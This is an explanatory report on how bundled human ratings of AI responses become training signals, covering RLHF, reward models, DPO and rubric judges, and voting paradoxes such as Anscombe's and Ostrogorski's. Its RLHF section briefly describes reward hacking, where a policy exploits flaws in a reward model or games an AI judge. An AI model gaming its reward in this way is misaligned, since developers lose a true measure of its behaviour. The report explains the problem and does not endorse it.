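# Aggregating bundled human feedback into training signals for AI systems

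## What is bundled feedback, and how does it become a training signal?

Bundled feedback is a single verdict on several things at once. Suppose someone describes their symptoms to an AI system and gets an answer with a correct diagnosis, the wrong dose of the right drug, and a kind tone. They click the thumbs-up. The company now has a prompt, a response and one mark of approval, but no record of which parts the person approved of. The person may have overlooked the wrong dose, or may have noticed it and been grateful for the rest.

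A legislator's vote on a bill with three clauses is also bundled feedback, because a single yes or no covers all three. Opinions for and against three clauses can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, but the vote can take only two values, so it cannot show which clauses the legislator supports. With ten clauses, there are 1,024 combinations and still only two possible votes. Groups accept this limitation because bundling saves time. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) uses the example of a group ordering pizza, where nobody wants a separate vote on every topping. Such votes are a subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions when their members disagree.

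An *item* is one separable part of what people judge, such as a clause of the bill or a part of the answer. A *bundle* is a set of items that people can judge only as a whole. A *voter* is a member of a group who has a right to a say in its decision. A *rater* is a person who judges AI responses to produce training data; many papers use annotator, labeler or evaluator instead. The person with the symptoms becomes a rater only if the company trains on the click. Some companies use such clicks only to compare their models with one another, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A *whole-response rating* is one score, thumbs-up or comparison for an entire response. An *item-level rating* is a separate judgment of one part or one quality.

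Two more terms come from the study of voting. A person has *separable preferences* if their view of one item does not depend on what the group decides about the others. Someone who wants a new bridge only if the same bill raises the fuel tax to pay for it does not have separable preferences over those two clauses. AI answers often contain items that depend on each other in this way. It makes little sense to approve of a dose without considering the diagnosis, for example, though one could approve of the answer's tone alone. The *issue-wise majority* is the result of taking the majority opinion on each item separately. If two of three legislators favour the first clause of a bill, two favour the second and one favours the third, the issue-wise majority keeps the first two clauses and drops the third. A vote on the whole bill can have a different result, which is the source of several voting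 paradoxes.

The comparison between bills and answers is limited because an AI response is harder to divide into items. Drafters number the clauses of a bill, but nobody marks where one item of a response ends and the next begins, and a quality like tone runs through the whole text. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) makes a related point about the options open to a group. If people must accept or reject each of *n* propositions, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with *n*, but everyone can still understand what the outcomes are. For a language model, it is much harder to settle whether the options are a handful of sampled responses, all possible responses, or probability distributions over responses.

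### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using whole-response ratings to change a model. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought it to production scale in 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes three stages. Developers first take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. They then sample several responses to the same prompt, ask raters to compare them, and fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model is now called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

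Developers rely on comparisons because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one. Lambert describes both ratings of a single response from 1 to 5 and five-point comparisons that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which leaves no room for a tie. Developers commonly train only on which response the rater preferred, and the Anthropic project reduced even its eight-point ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model. A slight preference and a strong one can therefore look the same in the data. The preferred response can also be wrong. The kind answer with the wrong dose may win because the alternative had the wrong diagnosis as well.

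To turn wins into scores, most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the kind answer with the wrong dose (A) has a score of 1.5, and a curt answer with the right diagnosis and the right dose (B) has a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 that a rater picks A. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

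In training, developers run this calculation in reverse: they know which response won each comparison and look for scores that make those results likely. For each comparison they compute a loss, log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's, and they adjust the reward model to lower the total. If a rater picks A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and the push to widen the gap between the scores is slight (0.27, the probability that the formula gave to B winning). If a rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the push to close the gap is 0.73. In both cases the push acts on the score of the whole response, so when A wins, its score goes up even though it contains the wrong dose.

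The reward model then has to score responses that no rater has seen. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify three generalizations at this step: from the rated responses to new ones, from the chosen prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to a wider population of users.

If developers simply pushed the policy towards the highest score, it could drift into text that exploits flaws in the reward model, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises

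average reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are the same. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty (Halpern and colleagues write it as 1/β, so a large β in their notation means a weak penalty). In the ideal case the solution has a simple form. The new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/λ).

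The choice of λ can greatly change the new policy. Suppose that the starting model produces only A and B, each half the time, with the scores above. With λ = 1, the new policy produces A 73% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With λ = 0.2, the ratio of A to B becomes e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the policy produces A more than 99% of the time, even though over a quarter of the raters' choices went to B. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that an error in the scores that looks minor when developers fit the reward model can become large once they optimise against it.

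*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for models with open weights. In the ideal solution, a response's score equals, up to a constant, λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

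Neither method can use the thumbs-up in the opening example directly, because the response was not compared with another. A variant called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation can learn from such unpaired ratings, as Conitzer and colleagues note. If raters have scored several responses to the same prompt, developers can also pair the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one.

In production, developers repeat the whole cycle as the model changes, because they prefer verdicts on responses from a recent version. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same survey arranges training methods by how much of a verbal judgment survives in the training signal, from methods that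 keep a full written critique to comparisons of whole responses, which it describes as the "maximal compression" of feedback. A very large number of one-bit verdicts still improves a model a great deal, even though each one discards most of what the rater thought.

### Human ratings beside other sources of reward in 2026

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers can often check a response automatically, against a known solution or a set of tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. For open-ended tasks, many developers have turned to *rubrics*, lists of criteria that an AI judge uses one by one to assess a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like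 criteria in the technical reports of four Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but adds that companies often document these practices only in part.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs most sharply from the older method. Its developers used rules and test cases for tasks that were easy to check. For all other tasks, they replaced the conventional reward model, which requires many human ratings, with the policy itself, which judged responses using rubrics. They still used a small, varied set of human annotations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates the environments in which AI agents act. Its training signal combines an AI judge's rubric scores with an automatic checker's verdicts in a nine-to-one ratio, partly to stop the policy from gaming the judge.

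Much of the shift is due to price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while an AI judge's verdict costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias, so its errors are systematic and end up in the model. In academic experiments, AI preferences perform about as well as human ones. Even so, the leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. People outside the companies don't know the exact balance between human and AI feedback.

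Replacing a human rater with an AI judge does not by itself unbundle the feedback, because an AI that picks the better of two whole responses produces the same kind of record as a human who does so.

### Aggregating over parts and aggregating over people

Raters' opinions of a response can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each rater and a column for each item in the response. Training requires a single number for the whole response. When raters judge whole responses, each rater first aggregates the opinions in their own row into one verdict, and the developer then aggregates the verdicts across raters.

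Raters do the first step of aggregation in their heads. Suppose, for simplicity, that a rater adds up a value for each item and clicks thumbs-up if the total is positive. One rater values the diagnosis at +3, the wrong dose at −2 and the tone at +1, for a total of +2 and a thumbs-up. Another gives +3, −5 and +1, for a total of −1 and a thumbs-down. Their clicks differ even though they agree about which items are good and which is bad. A third rater thinks the diagnosis is mistaken (−1), thinks the dose is right (+1) and loves the tone (+2). That total is also +2, so the third rater's click matches the first rater's even though they disagree on both medical questions.

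The developer's training procedure carries out the second step, usually without anyone having chosen a rule for it. Standard reward modelling treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared opinion. The 73% in the Bradley–Terry example could mean that every rater wavers and picks the kind answer 73 times in 100, or that 73 raters in 100 always pick it and the other 27, who care more about the dose, never do. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. Conitzer and colleagues call this approach a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Under ideal conditions, it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

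A group can also take the two steps in the other order. Issue-wise majority first pools opinions within each column, then combines the items. This requires item-level ratings, and somebody must still decide how to combine the items. In the rubric for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the AI judge scores five dimensions from 1 to 5, and the reward is their average times five. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 give the same reward, 21, as scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The formula makes explicit a trade-off that a human rater would have made privately, so other people can inspect and dispute it, but the policy still receives a single number.

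## What goes wrong when people vote on bundles, and does splitting them help?

A group can reach opposite decisions depending on whether people vote on a whole package or on each item separately, even if everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew attention to one such case in 1976. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three items. In the table, +1 means a voter favours an item and −1 means they oppose it. The last column shows how each person would vote on a package that accepts all three items, assuming people support a package whenever they agree with more than half of it.

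| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Accept all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Voter 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Voter 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Voter 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Majority | +1 (3–2) | +1 (3–2) | +1 (3–2) | No (3–2) |

Each item wins three to two, so the issue-wise majority accepts all of them. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each dislike two of the three items, so the package loses three to two. The opposite package, which rejects everything, would win three to two even though each item has majority support, a result known as *Anscombe's paradox*.

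This happens because of how the disagreements are spread across the voters. The full package matches nine of the fifteen opinions in the table and conflicts with six. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have two conflicts each, just enough to make them vote against the package. Voters 4 and 5 agree with all three items but would have voted yes if they agreed with only two, so their extra agreement doesn't change the result. Parties exploit the same effect when they draw electoral districts so that the other side wins a few seats by huge margins and narrowly loses the rest.

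The group could try a compromise that drops item 3. Voters 1 and 2 then agree with two of the three decisions, and the compromise passes four to one. However, the full package beats the compromise three to two in a direct vote, because the two differ only on item 3, which a majority wants. Rejecting everything still beats the full package, and the compromise beats rejecting everything by two votes to one, with voters 1 and 2 indifferent, so each of the three options loses to another.

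No other package would end the cycle. Baharav and colleagues point out that a package that goes against the majority on some item always loses to the same package with that item corrected. Only the issue-wise majority could therefore be a *Condorcet winner*, a package that loses to no other in a direct vote, and here it loses too. (Their argument assumes that all voters agree on how much each item matters.)

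### Party platforms and separate ballots

Moisei Ostrogorski raised a related objection to party government in 1902, which Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named *Ostrogorski's paradox* in 1976. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a small example in which two parties disagree on every item and each voter chooses the party they agree with on most items.

| | Economy | Social policy | Foreign affairs | Party vote |
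|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Mountain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Voter 2 | Plain | Plain | Mountain | Plain |
| Voter 3 | Mountain | Plain | Mountain | Mountain |
| Majority | Mountain | Plain | Mountain | Plain |

The Plain Party wins two to one, but most voters side with the Mountain Party on the economy and on foreign affairs. In the strict version of the paradox, most voters side with the losing party on every item. The five-voter table is an example of this if +1 stands for one party's positions and −1 for the other's.

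Researchers define the two paradoxes differently. Baharav and colleagues say Ostrogorski's paradox occurs whenever the issue-wise majority loses to any other package, and they treat Anscombe's as the special case in which it loses to its exact opposite. *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe* (Mbih and Valeu, 2016) uses a narrower definition of Ostrogorski's paradox, which compares the vote on one fixed platform with the number of its items that have majority support. It gives examples of each paradox occurring without the other.

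Separate votes can also produce a combination of decisions that few or no people voted for, as *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes. Suppose three voters decide on projects A, B and C. One votes for A and C, another for B and C, and the last for A and B. Each project passes two to one, so the group adopts all three, although nobody voted for all three.

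The US House of Representatives came close to this in 1993, when it approved both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% supported the trade agreement alone and 32% the budget alone. In Los Angeles County in 1990, about 1.8 million people voted on 28 statewide propositions, and none chose the combination that won in the county. Brams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since 28 yes-or-no decisions allow over 268 million combinations. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are a better example. About 26% of voters supported all three and 25% opposed all three, but the first and third won and the second lost, a combination that fewer than 6% had chosen.

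This paradox is less troubling than Anscombe's because a combination that nobody chose may still be a good compromise. In the example with projects A, B and C, every voter agreed with two of the three decisions. The paradox is a serious problem if voters care about the combination itself, as some of the Californians may have if they worried about the state's total debt.

### How much does a bundle cost on average?

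Hand-made examples prove that bundles can go wrong, but they don't show how much a group should expect to lose. Matthew Jones, Matthew Chervenak and Nicholas Christakis estimate that loss in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, the paper with the pizza example. In their model, *n* voters decide on *m* items, and both numbers are odd to avoid ties. Voters have separable preferences and weigh all items equally, so each item is worth +1 to a voter who favours it and −1 to one who opposes it. People vote for a bundle if its total value to them is positive.

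The researchers judge the result in two ways. The *utility score* is the decision's total value to all voters divided by *nm*, so it runs from −1 to 1. The *issue score* subtracts the number of items decided against the majority from the number decided as the majority wants, and divides the result by *m*. In one of their examples, five voters pass a bundle of three items by three votes to two. The voters hold eight favourable opinions and seven unfavourable ones, so the utility score is 1/15. But only one item has majority support, so the issue score is −1/3. Whether the group should have accepted the bundle depends on which score it cares about.

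If every opinion is a coin flip, the expected utility score of a bundled vote is approximately

2 / (π√(nm))

The yes and no voters mostly cancel out, leaving a surplus on the winning side that averages √(2n/π) people. Each of these people likes or dislikes the bundle by an average margin of √(2m/π) items. Multiplying these two averages and dividing by *nm* gives the formula. The score is positive because the group tends to accept bundles it likes and reject bundles it dislikes.

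The gain is very small, though. With 101 voters and 101 items, the expected score is about 0.006. Under the same assumptions, separate votes on all 101 items would score √(2/(πn)), or about 0.08, roughly thirteen times as much. But coin flips are the least favourable case for a bundle, and bundling loses little in a group that mostly agrees. If each opinion is favourable with probability *p* and the group is large, the score of a large bundle approaches |2p − 1|. At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.2, and separate votes would do no better, because nearly every item would pass anyway.

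The size of the vote for a bundle is a poor guide to how much support each item has. Suppose 21 voters consider a bundle of 15 items, and each votes yes only if they favour at least eight. Even if only three vote yes, all 15 items could have majority support. Suppose those three favour every item and the 18 opponents favour seven each. Each item then needs eight more supporters for a majority, or 15 × 8 = 120 in total. The opponents hold 18 × 7 = 126 favourable opinions, which can be spread so that every item gets at least eight. Even if all 21 voters reject the bundle, up to 13 of its items could have majority support. Similarly, if 21 raters clicked thumbs-up only when they liked most of the 15 items in an AI response, a low approval rate would not show that most of them disliked any particular item.

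Such extreme cases seldom arise by chance. In *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* (2020), Gehrlein and Merlin study the strict version, in which the winner holds the minority position on every item. They calculate that with three items and a large electorate, its probability stays below 2%, however closely voters follow party lines. With four items it is almost zero, even under an assumption that exaggerates the risk. These results don't cover cases where most items, but not all, are decided against the majority. Someone who controls the agenda could also arrange such outcomes deliberately.

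### Conditions that rule the paradoxes out

The simplest safeguard is broad agreement. Wagner (1983) proved in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* that the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides on the separate items average at least three-fourths of the voters. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to each disagree with more than half of the decisions. More than ½ × ½ = ¼ of all votes are then on the losing side, so the winning sides must average less than three-fourths. In the five-voter table, they average only three-fifths.

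Wagner extended the rule a year later in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*. If the winning sides average at least 1 − αβ of the voters, then at most a fraction β of the voters can disagree with more than a fraction α of the decisions. For example, with average majorities of 90%, at most 20% of voters can be on the losing side of more than half the decisions. Baharav and colleagues show that the three-fourths rule still holds when voters give the items different weights, as long as the averages use those weights. They also find a stronger result for voters who share the same weights. If every item has a three-fourths majority, the issue-wise majority cannot lose to any other package.

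Anscombe's paradox also cannot happen if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the items, according to a result by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé that Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) cite in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*. Voters 1 and 2 in the table exceed that limit because they disagree on two of the three items.

Laffond and Lainé also found a condition on the pattern of opinions that does not require large majorities. Suppose a town council lists six transport proposals in order, from the one that most favours cyclists to the one that most favours drivers. The council has *single-switch preferences* if every member accepts the proposals from one end of the list up to some point and rejects the rest, with members who lean towards cycling starting from the cyclists' end and those who lean towards driving starting from the other. Some proposals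 can be replaced with their opposites to make the order work. If such an order exists and members give the items the same weights, the issue-wise majority is always a Condorcet winner.

A computer can check this condition quickly, in time proportional to the size of the table of opinions. The four different ballots in the five-voter table are enough to violate it, and any larger group that contains the same pattern violates it too. Baharav and colleagues note that the chance of random opinions meeting the condition tends to zero as the numbers of voters and items grow. Real opinions are more orderly than random ones, but it seems unlikely that a large electorate would contain no exceptions.

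A group without any of these protections can still look for a package that can pass a vote and stays as close as possible to the majority's choice on each topic. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives an example with nine voters and seven topics. A majority favours yes on every topic, but five of the nine voters disagree with most of those decisions. If the group switches to no on two topics where the majority was only five to four, eight of the nine voters agree with most of the package. The switch only slightly reduces the number of individual opinions the package matches, from 39 to 37 out of 63.

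There is always a package that agrees with the issue-wise majority on more than half of the items and has at least as many supporters as opponents. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer give an efficient method for finding one. No higher level of agreement is guaranteed, and deciding whether a given group could keep one more majority decision is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The guarantee assumes that voters agree on how important each item is. Baharav and colleagues construct cases with only two different sets of importance weights among the voters, in which every package that survives a vote is arbitrarily far from the issue-wise majority.

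To find such a package, the group needs to know what its members think of each item. Statistical methods can estimate some of these opinions from votes on many different bundles. Otherwise the group has to ask them about smaller pieces.

### Splitting the bundle

Many institutions have rules for splitting bundles. In assemblies that allow *division of the question*, a member can ask for separate votes on parts of a motion that make sense on their own. Most US states have a *single-subject rule*, which forbids legislators to combine unrelated matters in one bill, although judges have to decide what counts as one subject. Survey designers avoid *double-barrelled questions*, such as "Is the bus service cheap and reliable?", because someone who finds the buses cheap but always late has no good answer. Asking for one score for both the accuracy and tone of an AI response creates the same problem.

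A voter who likes a candidate's position on schools but dislikes the same candidate's position on guns has only one vote to cast on both. Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, argue that policy on an issue can therefore stray far from what most citizens want, even when candidates compete hard for votes. A citizens' initiative unbundles the issue by putting it on the ballot by itself, which forces a closer link between policy and public opinion. Their argument is theoretical and comes with caveats, and it supports allowing initiatives only if it is bad for policy to stray from majority opinion on single issues.

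Even a random split helps on average. If a group divides *m* items at random into *k* equal sub-bundles, each contributes about (2/π)√(nm/k) to the total utility, so the expected total is √k times that of the single bundle. Four sub-bundles double it and sixteen double it again, so the first few cuts add the most per extra vote. The approximation breaks down once the sub-bundles contain only a few items.

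Splitting a bundle can help on average and still produce odd results in particular cases. Jones and colleagues imagine three diners who like vegetable toppings but dislike meat, three who like meat but dislike vegetables, and one who likes everything. A pizza with every topping loses six to one, because the first six people each dislike slightly more toppings than they like. The seller then offers the meat toppings alone, and they pass four to three with the votes of the meat-eaters and the person who likes everything. The vegetables pass four to three in the same way, so the group ends up with the pizza it rejected.

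In simulations with random opinions, splitting a bundle in two at random reversed the whole decision in this way in 3.3% of cases with 11 voters and 11 items, and in 8.6% with 1,001 of each. The reversed decision may be the better one, but a group can get a different decision on every item just by holding two votes instead of one.

A sensible-looking split can also make matters worse. Suppose someone puts all the popular items in one sub-bundle and all the unpopular items in another, expecting the group to accept the first and reject the second. Jones and colleagues construct a case with 13 voters and 21 items in which the opposite happens. Eleven items have majority support, but only two voters accept the sub-bundle containing them. Ten voters accept the sub-bundle of the other ten items, which lack majority support. The group therefore rejects every popular item and accepts every unpopular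 one, for an issue score of −1.

### Manipulating the agenda

The case with 13 voters is artificial, but a person who chooses the sub-bundles can produce similar results with ordinary groups. Jones and colleagues imagine an agenda-setter who has no vote, knows everyone's opinions and wants the minority position on every item. They generated random opinions on 13 items and tried every way of dividing the items into odd-sized sub-bundles. For almost every group, the agenda-setter could get more than two-thirds of the items decided against the majority, and in the most extreme case, 12 of the 13.

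They then repeated the search using real opinions from a 2020 survey of American voters on 11 political questions, including a ban on assault-style weapons, higher taxes on millionaires and free trade agreements. From the respondents, they formed 1,000 imaginary committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and eleven others. In every committee, the agenda-setter could get more than half of the items decided against the majority, usually seven or eight of the 11. In one committee it was ten, and the majority got its way only on free trade.

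The test probably overstates the danger in some respects. The researchers began with 15 questions and left out the four with the most agreement, which would have been the hardest to manipulate. They also removed everyone who gave a neutral answer to any of the remaining questions, which left 844 of 8,280 respondents. And no real agenda-setter knows every member's opinion on every item or can count on members to vote sincerely while being manipulated. Still, a committee chair may know enough to carry out part of the manipulation, and the margin in the experiment was large. The researchers conclude that a group with complete information about its members' opinions should use it to decide each item separately.

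Nobody can manipulate the result in this way if every item gets its own vote. Joseph Kadane showed in 1972 that if an assembly automatically divides every question, the package made up of the median position on each item beats any other. The cycle among the five voters also disappears, because the assembly never compares whole packages. A rule that allows only some division gives less protection, because somebody has to decide which items to separate.

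### Reasons to keep bundles

Bundles save effort as well as time, because a member who feels strongly about a few of the items may not need to study the others. Separate questions produce better information only if people answer them, and some voters don't. In Los Angeles County, between 7% and 16% of voters abstained on each of the 28 propositions, and the most common voting pattern was to leave all of them blank.

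Bundles also let votes reflect how much people care about each issue, a factor that the model of Jones and colleagues leaves out. Suppose that three districts each want a bridge. A bridge is worth 5 to its own district and costs each of the other two districts 2. In separate votes, every bridge loses two to one, even though its total value is positive. If a single bill covers all three, each district gains 5 and pays 4, so the bill passes unanimously.

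Bundling lets a minority with strong feelings get what it wants, but it can also pass wasteful projects by letting a majority shift costs to others. Suppose each bridge is worth only 3 to its own district, so its total value is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Two districts can write a bill for just their own bridges. Each of them gains 3 and pays 2, and the bill passes two to one. The third district pays 4 and gets nothing, which leaves the three districts worse off by 2 in total.

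Splitting the bill doesn't necessarily prevent either result. The representatives of two districts can promise to vote for each other's bridges, which recreates the bundle across separate votes. Jones and colleagues assume that every item matters equally to everyone, partly to exclude such *vote trading*, and they regard its interaction with bundling as an open question. In real politics, people disagree about which issues matter most. Baharav and colleagues mention a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that found very large differences between supporters of the main American parties in how important they considered various issues.

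The last argument for bundles is that some items should be decided together. If a legislature votes to hire more teachers and then, in a separate vote, refuses to raise the taxes to pay for them, few of its members may have wanted that combination.

### When one item depends on another

Separate votes work badly in such cases because each one asks a question that the voter can't answer without knowing the result of the others. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give the example of two propositions, one to lengthen prison sentences and one to build new prisons. A voter who believes that the prisons are already overcrowded might rank the possible results as follows:

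1. longer sentences and new prisons
2. neither
3. new prisons only
4. longer sentences only

A voter might want new prisons only if sentences are going to get longer. The ballot allows only a yes or no on new prisons, so the voter has to guess what the majority will decide about sentences, and may regret the vote.

Suppose two voters have this ranking, and two others have the same one except that they put "neither" first and "longer sentences and new prisons" second. A fifth voter wants longer sentences but refuses to pay for new prisons. If everyone votes for their favourite combination, longer sentences pass three to two and new prisons fail three to two. The group has chosen longer sentences without new prisons, the worst result for four of its five members. The case for following the majority on each issue is much weaker here, because a vote for or against new prisons no longer reflects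 the voter's opinion of new prisons alone.

A shared budget causes a similar problem. In the example of projects A, B and C, each voter may have chosen only two because there was no money for a third. Every ballot was affordable, but majorities approved all three projects, which the group could not pay for. Grandi proves that when an odd number of voters all cast ballots that satisfy some constraint, the result of separate majority votes is certain to satisfy it only if the constraint breaks down into conditions on at most two items each.

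Two items are safe because if A and B both pass, more than half of the voters accepted each, so at least one voter must have accepted both. With three items, the majorities need not have any voter in common, so all three can pass even if no voter accepts all three. For the same reason, a group's majority opinions can logically contradict one another, which theorists call the discursive dilemma.

It is less clear how often people's preferences depend on each other in this way. Brams and colleagues count the possible rankings of all combinations of decisions. With two propositions, 8 of the 24 strict rankings are separable in this report's sense, and with three propositions only 384 of 40,320 are, or less than 1%. But these figures treat every ranking as equally likely, and real opinions aren't random. Jones and colleagues cite survey research by Dean Lacy (2001) that found separable preferences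 more often than not, even on related questions. A group therefore has to check whether its own items affect each other, as prison sentences and prison places clearly do and most pairs of pizza toppings probably don't.

When items depend on each other, the group can vote on them one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. In the prison example, the two voters who wanted neither measure would switch to supporting new prisons after learning that longer sentences had passed, and new prisons would then pass four to one. The group can also vote directly on combinations of items. Brams and colleagues suggest that voters could approve as many combinations as they like, or they could rank the combinations and the group could use the Borda method to count the rankings.

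Voting on combinations of propositions would let a voter say that longer sentences are acceptable only with new prisons, which neither a single vote on the bundle nor two separate votes can express. It is practical for two or three related propositions, which have four or eight combinations. Somebody must still decide in advance which propositions belong together, and each added proposition doubles the number of combinations.

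## Can opinions on single items be recovered from verdicts on bundles?

Often nobody can split a bundle, or the only data are old verdicts on whole bundles. People's verdicts on several bundles with different contents may still reveal what they think of the parts.

The verdict on one bundle is never enough to recover opinions on its items, because even an exact score gives only a total, and different item values can add up to the same total.

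Suppose instead that a person scores three bundles, and that each score is the sum of what the items in the bundle are worth to them:

- {A, B} = 3
- {A, C} = 1
- {B, C} = 0

Each item appears in two bundles, so the three scores add up to twice the value of A, B and C together. The scores add up to 4, so the three items together are worth 2. B and C together are worth 0, so A is worth 2. In the same way, B is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and C is worth 2 − 3 = −1. The person dislikes C, although they gave no bundle a negative score.

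The contents of the bundles matter as well as their number. If the three bundles are {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {C}, A and B always appear together, so the scores reveal only the sum of their values. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call this problem *aliasing*. They give the example of an experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's name, face and country of origin together, so researchers could not tell which of them affected people's answers. To recover the values of *m* items from additive scores, a researcher needs *m* bundles, none of whose scores can be calculated from the others.

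### Interactions between items

The calculation above assumes that preferences are separable. Suppose A and B are worth an extra 1 when they appear together, as a diagnosis and the matching dose might be. The score for {A, B} rises to 4 and the other two stay the same. The same arithmetic gives A = 2.5, B = 1.5 and C = −1.5. A and B each gain half of the bonus, and C looks worse than it is, though it has no part in the bonus. These wrong values reproduce all three scores exactly, so there is no sign of a mistake.

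A score for {A, B, C} would reveal the error, because the person would give 3 and the wrong values predict 2.5. But it would not fully explain the error. The four scores fit the true values with a bonus for A and B, but they also fit values of 2, 2 and −2 for A, B and C with a bonus of 1 for A and C.

The number of unknowns grows quickly if any set of items can have its own bonus or penalty. The table includes the empty bundle's baseline score, which was set to zero in the example.

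| Items | Unknowns with no interactions | With interactions between pairs | With all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

A model that includes every interaction among *m* items has 2^*m* unknowns, one for each possible bundle. A person would have to score every bundle, and no score would help to predict another. Any method that recovers item values from fewer bundles must therefore assume something about the interactions, usually that most are zero or small.

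### What yes-or-no answers lose

A yes or no gives the researcher only an inequality, rather than the equation that a score provides. Suppose the person in the original example accepts any bundle worth more than zero. They accept {A, B} and {A, C} and refuse {B, C}. These answers fit the true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, but they also fit 10, −5 and −5, which would mean the person dislikes B. Even answers about every possible bundle would not reveal how strongly the person feels, because multiplying all the values by ten changes none of the answers.

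Choices between two bundles can also fail to show whether someone likes or dislikes an item. If every bundle contains exactly two items, someone who values items A, B and C at 2, 1 and −1 makes the same choices as someone who values them at 12, 11 and 9, even though only the first person dislikes C.

It helps if people are a little inconsistent. Suppose the chance that a person accepts a bundle follows the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, with the bundle's value in place of the difference in scores. They would then accept {A, B} about 95% of the time, {A, C} 73% of the time and {B, C} half the time. A researcher who knew these rates could use the formula to recover the bundle values of 3, 1 and 0. That would take many answers about each bundle, and the result would depend on the curve being right. Few people would answer the same question dozens of times, so researchers usually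 pool answers from many people.

### One person's opinions and the average opinion

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns each of 300 people one of the three bundles to score. Each person's score doesn't reveal their own opinion of A. But the people who scored {A, B} are a random sample, so their average score estimates the average value of A plus the average value of B. If the averages for the three bundles are 3, 1 and 0, the average values of the items are 2, 1 and −1.

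An average of 2 for item A could come from an even split between people who value it at 6 and people who value it at −2. To detect such a split, researchers need several answers from each person. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) gave respondents 12 choices, each between three versions of a programme. It used a *mixed logit* model, which treats people's values as draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they vary. Respondents differed significantly in how much they valued financial and charitable incentives, among other features. The model let these values vary between people but gave everyone the same sensitivity to cost.

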